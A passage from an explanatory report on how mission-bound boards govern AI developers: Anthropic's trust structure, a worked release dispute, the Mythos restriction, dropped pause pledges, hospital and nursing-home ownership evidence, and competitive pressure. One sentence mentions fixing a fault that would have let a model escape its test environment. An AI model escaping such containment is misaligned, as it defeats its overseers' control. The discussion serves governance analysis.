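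The trust's fourth seat was empty in early October because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. By loops's count, that left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. So for more than four months, the trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to elect. If the board had split evenly over releasing a model, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

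Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but they exempt Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

### The trustees and their limits

The trust has five seats, four of them filled when Anthropic published its prospectus in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

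Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The managers whom the trust is meant to check therefore have some influence over the choice, while public shareholders have no part in it. Turnover has been high. Only Shah remains of the first five trustees. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, in January, but he was no longer a trustee in October.

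Zvi Mowshowitz calls the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The four trustees' backgrounds support this. They know about health, security, economics and physics, but none made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, had that background, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Trustees without it may still be good at weighing benefits against harms, which is not a technical skill, but they will depend more on others to estimate how large the harms might be.

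The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors they elect can. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trustees could not remove any employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the trust exercises its power through the composition of the board.

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust also has no right to halt a release. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust received advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The charter also prevented board packing by requiring the trust's consent to a change in the board's size, unless the trust would elect at least half of any new directors.

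Fried and Reiter found another limit in an earlier version of the charter. Some major decisions could require the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders. The trust's majority of four directors out of seven is only 57%, so it might not have been enough. The charter that loops examined in October no longer contained the rule, although a private agreement with investors may have kept something like it.

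The trust's purpose gives its trustees wide discretion. The directors of OpenAI's Foundation must serve only the mission, but Anthropic's trustees have the same three aims as the company: the public benefit, shareholders' returns and the interests of others the company affects. Fried and Reiter conclude that the trustees never have to ignore investors and could always put them first. Shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, but the public cannot.

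### What it takes to end the trust

Anthropic has a failsafe provision that lets other people end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Morley and colleagues, who helped design it, wrote that a supermajority of shareholders could use it and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. They called the trust a "modest experiment", and the failsafe protected investors in case the experiment went wrong. Anthropic did not publish the size of the majority, which Fried and Reiter still described as unspecified in May 2026.

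NPR reports that, under the terms for the listed company, ending the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

The second condition would have no effect if the founders' own 50.1% counted towards that majority. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, and Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees. Neither would need to mention employees if the founders could overrule the trust alone. So the founders most likely need votes from other people, and employees probably have a say through their Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters.

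The new terms move power from investors to founders. Under the 2023 version, a large enough group of investors might have ended the trust against the founders' wishes, but now a single founder can prevent it. Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because investors could remove guardians who did too much, but outside investors can now do so only if every founder agrees. If the trustees and founders together decided to give up a great deal of profit, a public shareholder could sell her shares or try to sue, but could not vote them out.

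### A dispute over two months of testing

Suppose that Dario Amodei wants to release a new model at once and the trustees want two more months of tests. All seven seats on the board are filled. The dispute could go as follows:

1. The trustees ask the four directors they elected to support a delay. They cannot order one themselves.
2. If all four agree, the board votes 4–3 to wait. The same majority can dismiss Amodei if he refuses.
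3. If one of the four sides with Amodei, the trustees can remove that director and elect another.
4. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to get rid of the trust's directors, because the Class F share has no vote on those seats. To win, they have to persuade the trustees or end the trust.

The result depends on who joins each side. The table assumes that the founders cannot supply the shareholder majority by themselves.

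| Want to wait | Want to release now | Who can prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | All seven founders and most other voters | Founders, by ending the trust |
| Trustees and one founder | Six founders and most other voters | Trustees |
| Trustees and most other voters | All seven founders | Trustees |
| Trustees and founders | Nearly all public shareholders | Trustees and founders |
| All seven founders | Trustees | Trustees, unless the founders win enough votes to end the trust |

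On paper, the trustees are strong. They lose only to a united group of founders with wide support, and public shareholders never win without the founders' help. As the last row shows, the trust could also push the company towards more risk, for instance if the trustees thought a model would save so many patients that further testing was a mistake.

Both sides would have to act quickly. A listed company normally needs weeks to arrange a shareholder vote, so much of the two months might pass before the founders could end the trust. The trustees' remedy may be just as slow, since they would have to find a new director willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute, and they left Kreps's seat empty for months even without one.

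The founders might be able to influence the trustees without ending the trust. Trustees who expected to lose a vote might settle for two weeks of tests instead of two months, and outsiders would never learn that the failsafe had affected their decision.

Much would depend on the staff. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. If news of the delay made the share price fall by 5%, the average employee would lose $2.2 million on paper. Each founder would lose more than $1 billion. Tallarita expects the share price to react when the company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, and investors to respond by pressuring the company.

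Many employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, as Sarah Kreps of Cornell told NPR, and they could side with the trustees in a dispute. But if the staff don't know the trustees when the dispute begins, the trustees may get no more support than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

### Restricting Claude Mythos

No such dispute has become public, so the evidence about how Anthropic weighs social benefits and costs comes from decisions its leaders appear to have agreed on.

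In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to its Claude Mythos model. Tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which would make it useful to hackers. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against some dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry. It still offered the original Mythos only to selected partners.

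The delay probably cost Anthropic a noticeable but bearable amount. Mowshowitz's figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If releasing Mythos to everyone would have raised revenue by a tenth, the two-month delay cost the company a little under $0.8 billion in revenue.

Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the trust and the founders were aligned, which helped them delay the release. He added that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. A company that is ahead loses fewer customers by waiting, so the decision is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

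Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks and hospitals, the company could have expected lawsuits, stricter laws and angry customers, some of them victims. OpenAI later delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of similar abilities. A profit-seeking board that looked a year ahead might also have waited.

The trust may have supported the restriction, but as far as the public record shows, it did not have to impose it. The founders' views and the company's long-term interest are enough to explain the restriction.

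### The Pentagon and Palantir

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, a decision that is harder to explain by the profit motive. The company may have hoped to please its staff and other customers, but OpenAI, which also had staff and customers to please, signed a contract with the Pentagon.

Here, too, the founders' convictions seem to be the main reason. A founder-controlled company with no trust could also have refused, just as Mark Zuckerberg could refuse a contract at Meta whatever the other shareholders thought. But the founders did not yet have their 50.1% in February. Because the trust could elect most of the directors, investors who disliked the refusal could not elect a new board to reverse it. The trust may therefore have helped simply by controlling those seats.

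Anthropic had not rejected defence work in general. In November 2024 it had announced a partnership with Palantir, a defence contractor whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. The partnership let American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude. Speaking to NPR, Kreps asked what part of that was "AI for humanity".

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. On that view, both helping a democracy's armed forces and refusing to help it spy on its own citizens can serve Anthropic's mission. The position is coherent, but another board that sincerely wanted to benefit humanity could have turned Palantir down.

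### A promise that became more expensive

The same month it fell out with the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if safeguards lagged. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, the company was worth about $4 billion when it made that promise in September 2023. Employees had told one critic that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

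By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and a pause would have cost far more than before. Fried and Reiter quote a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a rival had released one that was as good or better, and they attribute the change to competition.

A good argument for the new rule is that holding back a dangerous model protects the public less if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. But Anthropic created the trust for rare decisions like this one. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, so it could have replaced directors who supported the change. It did not publicly oppose the change. The trustees may have agreed with the founders' reasoning or decided that they could not win.

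The two February decisions are consistent if the founders believe that Anthropic must stay among the leading developers to do any good. Refusing the Pentagon lost Anthropic money and goodwill but did not threaten that position, whereas a long pause in training would have.

### Why Anthropic chose this design

Anthropic adopted the trust in June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. During OpenAI's crisis, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at his company, and he said it could not.

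Israel was right that the trustees could not fire the chief executive directly. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less certain. She told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but that she could see something similar happening. A board majority chosen by the trust could still dismiss Amodei, but it would then face the same threat of mass resignations that defeated OpenAI's board.

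Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons why Anthropic has not had a public crisis of its own. The company is young, its leaders may get along, and the trustees have less power than OpenAI's directors and less reason to clash with investors. The trustees also do not sit on the company's board. Fried and Reiter do not know which of these matters, but they are confident that the failsafe makes a crisis less likely.

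### Pressure after the listing

Kreps thinks that making so many employees rich will "raise the temperature and egos" inside the company. Amodei replied to such worries on the day the shares began trading. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the money from the listing strengthened its resolve.

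The money makes Anthropic less dependent on its next investors. But Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in cash before the listing and $107 billion raised in it. Anthropic will need to earn most of the difference by selling AI, so a long delay to a major model could threaten its ability to pay.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic, in its prospectus, plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. He takes the document to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, although on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. A prospectus is a legal document aimed at investors, so it may understate what the founders would do for the mission, but investors will still quote it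 if they think the founders have gone too far.

Gadinis doubts that AI development will stop or pause, and thinks society has to work with the companies because they know their models best. That is a reason to want well-informed people inside the company who can disagree with its managers. The trustees have the legal power to put such people on the board, but no outsider can make them use it.

### When the founders leave

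The founders lose their right to choose three directors once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in Founder LLC for 90 days. Class A shareholders would presumably elect those three directors from then on. The trust's right to elect directors has no expiry date, and it would still elect the majority. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that hostile investors could not replace all of their directors in one year.

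Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trustees would no longer share power with founders who have their own views about safety, and the choice of trustees would matter much more than it does today. They might be more cautious than the founders, but they could also elect directors who put investors first in every decision, because shareholders' returns are one of the trust's stated purposes.

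## What hospitals, nursing homes and foundation-owned companies show

OpenAI and Anthropic are too few and too young to show whether a mission-bound board changes how a business treats the public. Hospitals and nursing homes provide far more evidence, because both nonprofits and for-profit companies have run them in the United States for decades. Charitable foundations also control many ordinary businesses, especially in Denmark.

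All of these comparisons are subject to selection bias. Founders who care about a mission are more likely to choose a nonprofit form, so a nonprofit may behave better because of its people rather than its legal form. A patient choosing a hospital doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but a government deciding whether to require mission-bound boards at every AI developer does, because a law can change a company's form but not its founders' motives.

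### Which services hospitals offer

Nonprofits run most American hospitals, and for-profit companies and governments run the rest. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz (2005) tested whether the three kinds of owner choose different services. She used annual surveys of urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and sorted more than 30 services by profitability. Heart surgery paid well because most patients had Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Emergency psychiatric care tended to lose money because many patients were poor or uninsured.

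The table shows the average share of hospitals that offered each service, after Horwitz adjusted for their size, teaching status, region and local population.

| Service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable) | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Emergency psychiatric care (unprofitable) | 41% | 48% | 56% |

For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer the profitable service and the least likely to offer the unprofitable one. Nonprofits fell in between for both.

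Home care is an even better test, because it went from profitable to unprofitable during the study. Medicare paid a fixed sum for a hospital stay but paid separately and generously for care after the patient left. Between 1988 and 1996, the share of for-profit hospitals offering home care rose from 17.5% to 60.9%, while the nonprofit share rose from 40.9% to 51.7%. Congress cut the payments in 1997, and by 2000 the for-profit share had fallen by 37.5 percentage points and the nonprofit share by 7.7.

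For-profit hospitals thus reacted at least four times as strongly in both directions. Horwitz doubts that they were responding to patients' medical needs. The result supports the view that a government can steer profit-seeking boards by changing what they earn, but it also shows that they will quickly exploit a payment that is too generous.

Nonprofit hospitals behaved more like for-profit hospitals when they had for-profit neighbours. Where for-profit hospitals had at least a fifth of admissions, nonprofits were 5.4 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery than nonprofits elsewhere. From 1994, they were also about 7 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care. The reason is unclear, but Horwitz and Nichols suggest in *Rural Hospital Ownership* that for-profit rivals may take the profitable patients and leave nonprofits short of money, or that something else about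 those areas encourages this behaviour.

Horwitz tried to account for selection by repeating her comparison among hospitals in the same local market, and again among hospitals whose size and surroundings made them about equally likely to have a given type of owner. The main results held up, but neither method can adjust for what managers care about. She did not rely on hospitals that changed owners, because they were few and often losing money. Her study is good evidence that nonprofit hospitals behave differently, but weaker evidence that turning a for-profit hospital into a nonprofit would change its behaviour.

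The pattern persisted in a 2022 update covering 2,500 urban hospitals. Horwitz and Nichols found nonprofits 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profit hospitals to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals 9 points more likely, according to Healthcare Dive. But they could not establish which type offered the better mix of services, Medical Economics reported. A town may need a psychiatric ward more than a third heart surgery unit, but the public doesn't necessarily need every service that loses money.

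### What hospitals did with extra money

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, dealt with selection differently, by studying how the same hospitals reacted when California changed what it paid them. In 1990 the state created a programme for hospitals where at least 25% of costs came from treating patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people. Qualifying hospitals received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. A hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients.

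Duggan followed 397 hospitals from before the change until 1995. Nonprofits pursued the money as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did. Under Glaeser and Shleifer's model, they would have pursued it less eagerly, since their managers could not keep it. Both kinds of hospital drew Medicaid patients away from public hospitals, whose share of those patients fell from more than 42% to 29% in five years. The programme gave hospitals almost no new reason to treat uninsured patients, and the public hospitals' share of them rose from 38% to 48%.

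The two kinds of private hospital also used the money similarly. For every $100 from the programme, a nonprofit's net worth rose by $85 and a for-profit hospital's by $100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the money went into financial assets. Neither kind spent significantly more on running the hospital, or on buildings and equipment. Duggan also found no sign that infant deaths fell faster in areas where more Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals.

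Duggan concludes that the people running nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than those running for-profit ones. That may go too far, because a nonprofit can spend its savings on patients later, and managers who were unsure the programme would last had a reason to save. But selection makes the result more damaging to nonprofits, because if caring people had tended to choose nonprofit hospitals, the two groups should have behaved differently even if the legal form had no effect.

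Horwitz and Duggan can both be right. A nonprofit hospital may keep a psychiatric ward that loses money and still pursue a large new payment as eagerly as any company. If AI developers are similar, a mission-bound board might protect a safety team that a profit-seeking board would cut, but pursue a very large contract just as eagerly.

For-profit hospitals may also benefit the public by avoiding waste. In *The Effects of Hospital Ownership on Medical Productivity*, Kessler and McClellan studied older Americans hospitalized for heart attacks between 1985 and 1996. Areas with for-profit hospitals spent about 2.4% less on hospital care than areas without them, and their patients did about as well. A comparison of only unprofitable services would leave out this benefit.

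### Nursing homes

Under Hansmann's theory, nonprofit nursing homes should have an advantage over for-profit ones, because many residents are too frail or confused to judge their care or move elsewhere. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003 in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (2009). In 40 studies, all the statistically significant results favoured nonprofit homes, and in three they all favoured for-profit homes. The other 39 had mixed results or found no clear difference.

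When Comondore and colleagues combined the results, nonprofit homes provided 11% more staff time, or about 25 extra minutes a day for each resident. About six fewer residents in every thousand (0.59 percentage points) had pressure ulcers, which are painful sores from lying or sitting in one position for too long. Nonprofit homes also seemed to tie residents down less often and break fewer rules, but those differences could have been due to chance.

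Nobody has randomly assigned owners to nursing homes, so these studies can only adjust for differences between the homes and their residents, such as age, illness and who pays, and some did so more thoroughly than others. The results also varied widely between studies, and neither the country, the period nor the quality of the adjustments explained why. Comondore and colleagues estimate that, if ownership caused the difference in ulcers, about 7,000 of the 80,000 American residents with ulcers had them because their homes were for-profit.

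Newer studies from other countries mostly agree. *Resident funding and care home quality*, a 2025 study of England, found that homes run by charities and other nonprofits were 1.35 times as likely as for-profit homes to be rated Good or Outstanding, and local authority homes were 2.18 times as likely. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, a 2026 Australian study, found that residents of both for-profit and nonprofit homes had a higher risk of going to hospital than residents of government homes. Nonprofit homes had lower death rates than for-profit and government homes, but only in some regions.

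Some of the advantage of nonprofit nursing homes may be better care at a higher price. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,168 German homes and found that the for-profit ones provided lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10% less. *Where’s the evidence?*, a 2017 review, covered six studies that compared costs by type of ownership, and all six found for-profit homes the cheapest. Whether society gains depends on how much the extra care is worth to residents and on what else they or taxpayers could have done with the money.

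*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, bought American nursing homes. The data covered 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays and about 12,400 homes, all of them for-profit, from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes.

Gupta and colleagues had to account for two kinds of selection. Private equity firms do not buy nursing homes at random, so the study compared each home with itself before the purchase and checked that deaths were not already rising. The homes also took in healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison understated the harm, showing deaths rising by only about 2%.

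Gupta and colleagues corrected for the change in patients by comparing them according to how near they lived to a private equity home. People tend to choose a nursing home close to where they live, so this distance strongly affects where they go, but it has no apparent connection with how sick they are. The comparison showed that going to a private equity home raised the chance of dying during the stay or the 90 days after it by 11%.

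In the study, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled, which may explain why quality fell. The homes did hire more registered nurses, and care for the sickest patients seems not to have worsened. Quality fell mainly in homes that relied heavily on Medicare for their income. Gupta and colleagues think private equity owners would behave better if the government's payments rewarded good results for patients.

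The method leaves some doubt about homes that private equity firms chose not to buy. Other studies have been less negative. A study of five Ohio chains, for example, found little decline in quality, though it did not examine deaths. The research is still limited. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) found only 12 studies of private equity in American nursing homes that met its criteria.

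The study shows that a stronger profit motive can kill people when customers cannot judge quality and somebody else pays. The homes were already for-profit before the purchase, so profit-seeking owners differ a great deal, but the study doesn't show that nonprofit owners would have prevented the deaths.

### Companies that foundations control

Hospitals and nursing homes are unusual businesses, but in parts of Europe foundations control many kinds of companies. Such companies are rare in the United States because tax rules discourage them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the evidence as mixed but fairly positive. Most studies find that foundation-owned companies perform about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less research on how they treat the public, but it suggests they do as well as ordinary companies or better.

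The financial record of foundation-owned companies is evidence against critics who expect a board that nobody can vote out to run a business badly. But selection may make that record look better. A founder cannot leave a failed company to a foundation, so foundations tend to start with companies that work. Cautious founders who want their companies to last may also be more likely to choose foundation ownership, in which case some of the stability comes from the founders.

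Even if foundation control makes companies more stable, most of these foundations have an easier job than OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter illustrate the difference with the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey and appoints all its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of the OpenAI Foundation do. But the trust exists to pay for a school, so its trustees need Hershey to make money. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors must put shareholders first. The trustees' interests may still differ from other investors' in smaller ways, and Hershey's directors may defer to the trustees' preferences.

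The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the company's shareholder-elected directors. It aims to give the company a stable basis for business and research, and to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It can provide that stability just by keeping control, which makes a takeover nearly impossible. Its other aims require a steady flow of cash from the company, which other investors also want.

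Suppose a trust like Hershey's controlled the AI developer in the hypothetical release decision. Two months of testing would cost the company $0.5 billion, leaving less money for the school, and the school would get none of the $1.8 billion gain to outsiders. The trustees would have the same reason as any investor to release the model at once. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, would lose about $130 million that it could have given away, but under its mission it should also count the gain to outsiders.

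The Danish record is therefore good evidence that a company can prosper when investors do not control its board. It provides little evidence about whether such a board would give up a large profit to protect strangers, because most of these boards have never faced that choice.

Some companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares but does not control the company, because a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. The trust can accept lower profits without taking anything from public shareholders. But Bosch cannot raise money by selling shares to the public without changing this arrangement.

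### What carries over to AI

Gupta and colleagues could detect an 11% rise in deaths because they had records of millions of patients. An AI developer's board has no such records for rare disasters. This lack of data strengthens the case for weaker profit incentives, because a company can profit from a danger that nobody else sees. It also makes a mission-bound board harder to trust, since neither the directors nor outsiders can tell whether the board is doing its job well.

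Hospitals and nursing homes mostly help or harm their own customers, while the worst AI disasters would mostly hurt people with no connection to the developer. A profit-seeking board has even less reason to protect those people than to protect a patient, so a good mission-bound board could do more good in AI than in health care. But the evidence that it would do good is weaker for AI. The closest parallel to these outsiders is perhaps the uninsured patients in Duggan's study, since hospitals had little to gain from treating them. Nonprofit hospitals in that study did no better for them than for-profit hospitals did.

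Regulation probably makes hospitals with different owners more alike. Any hospital that takes Medicare patients and has an emergency room must stabilise everyone who arrives with an emergency it can treat, and Medicare sets many of the prices. AI developers face fewer rules, so their boards have more room to act on their own values, and ownership could matter more in AI than in hospitals. A board's mistakes would then have larger effects, as would its good decisions. The home care episode suggests that if governments attached large penalties or rewards to AI safety, profit-seeking boards would respond quickly, while mission-bound boards might respond less.

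The strongest reason not to apply the hospital evidence to AI is that AI companies need much more capital. In Horwitz's study, a typical MRI scanner cost about $1.5 million, and nonprofit hospitals were almost as likely as for-profit ones to have one (48% against 51%). They could borrow the money or ask donors for it instead of raising it from shareholders. OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft alone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on investors and given staff shares, so their boards face financial pressures that nonprofit hospitals do not. Even the nonprofit hospitals in Duggan's study, which had no shareholders, pursued revenue.

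AI developers may, however, have more money to spend on caution. Most nonprofit hospitals have small or negative profit margins, and they cut unprofitable services after the stock market fell in 2008, as Horwitz and Nichols noted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*. A developer with billions in cash that it hasn't already promised to suppliers could pay for two months of testing more easily than a struggling hospital can keep a psychiatric ward open.

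## Whether competition makes developers of every legal form behave alike

A board that is free to be careful may still achieve little, because it controls only one company. If Anthropic holds back a model, its customers can buy one from OpenAI or Google. Some critics conclude that directors' intentions hardly matter. They argue that any developer that waits loses the customers, investors and researchers it needs, so those that keep competing all behave in much the same way.

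*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that rivals can release something better in any week that a company holds back. Even if every developer thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first.

Mission-bound developers may feel this pressure more than their rivals do. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors who expect them to remain among the leading developers. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in spring 2026, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162*, and had filed to go public by June, according to *AI #172*. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its November listing and the private sale alongside it. Jasmine Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, expects the company to spend its new money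 on computing power to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds better AI, before its rivals.

### How much rivals can undo

In the invented release decision, two months of testing lowered the expected harm from 4.0 to 1.6, a reduction of 2.4. It cost 1.1 in lost profit and lost benefits to outsiders (all figures are in billions of dollars). A rival can undo part of that reduction, for instance by selling a poorly tested model to the customers who won't wait. If *s* is the share of the averted harm that rivals undo, waiting is worth it when

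2.4 × (1 − *s*) > 1.1,

which means that *s* must be less than about 54%. In terms of risk, waiting stops being worthwhile once the rivals' response adds more than 0.325 percentage points to the chance of the disaster.

This calculation holds the cost of waiting fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. Customers who switch to a rival still benefit from its model, and the rival earns profit that the cautious company gave up. The last column of the table instead assumes that rivals offset the same share of the costs as of the averted harm.

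| Share of averted harm that rivals undo | Harm still averted | Society's gain from waiting, cost fixed at 1.1 | Society's gain if rivals also make up that share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.96 | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| All | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |

If a cautious company waits and rivals replace the harm, benefits and profit of its model in equal proportion, waiting may achieve nothing, but it does no damage. Waiting makes things worse when the rival's model is about as dangerous but less useful, or when the rival is so careless that it adds more harm than the cautious company prevented.

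How much rivals undo also depends on the kind of danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use any capable model, so one company's refusal protects few people once a competitor sells an equivalent one. But if engineers fix a fault that would have let their own model escape from a test environment, a rival's release doesn't bring that fault back. Careful training and testing are therefore harder to undo than a decision not to sell.

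Competition can also lead two public-spirited boards to make choices that leave society worse off. Suppose that two developers face the same release decision, that the harm from waiting is fixed, and that if only one waits, the other's release undoes 60% of the benefit of waiting. Society loses 0.14 when one developer waits alone, so a board that cares only about society will release if it expects the other to release. Society would be 2.6 better off if both waited than if both released, and each board would wait if it were confident that the other would too.

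Two profit-seeking boards would need a penalty for releasing early, even if each were confident that the other would wait, because a company whose rival is waiting can release first and take the rival's customers. So two kinds of board that act alike today might act differently if they could verify each other's promises. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with companies that have no public mission, and a promise between the two would not bind those companies.

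### Pledges that depend on rivals

The strongest evidence that competition matters more than legal form is that developers with different legal forms have retreated from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Of the four, only Anthropic and OpenAI are mission-bound. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

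The companies may have had other reasons, such as the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that does not explain the conditions that refer to competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support slowing or pausing development under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would do so only if several well-funded companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that everyone could verify. Between 2024 and 2026, the four developers that weakened their pledges also reversed bans on military use.

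### The training delay at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Amodei, announced a pause that did not depend on rivals. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data.

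Amodei said the decision was not prompted by a safety incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic had raised the security and alignment standards it required before training and needed time to meet them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months.

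Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it had not made enough progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project estimated the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's researchers keep finding improvements during the delay that the postponed training run can use.

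A second promise may slow progress more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If this wait applied throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using their best existing model, which would be only slightly worse.

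These estimates measure when dangerous abilities arrive, and a delay can do good without changing that date much. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would have given a hostile government the model. A delay could also leave the next model with fewer faults, as the two months of testing did in the invented example. Rivals cannot easily undo either improvement.

Outsiders cannot check how much of this happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when the safety work is finished. The post also reports that in October the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but an index company was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds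 to buy. The rise therefore does not prove that investors approved of the delay, though they do not seem to have punished Anthropic for it.

As with the restriction of Claude Mythos, a profit-seeking board might have made the same choice, since a stolen model would cost its owners a great deal of money. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had paused its own largest training run for a few weeks. Both pauses came from mission-bound developers, as supporters of such boards would predict, but both developers were also at the front of the field.

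### Whether restraint spreads

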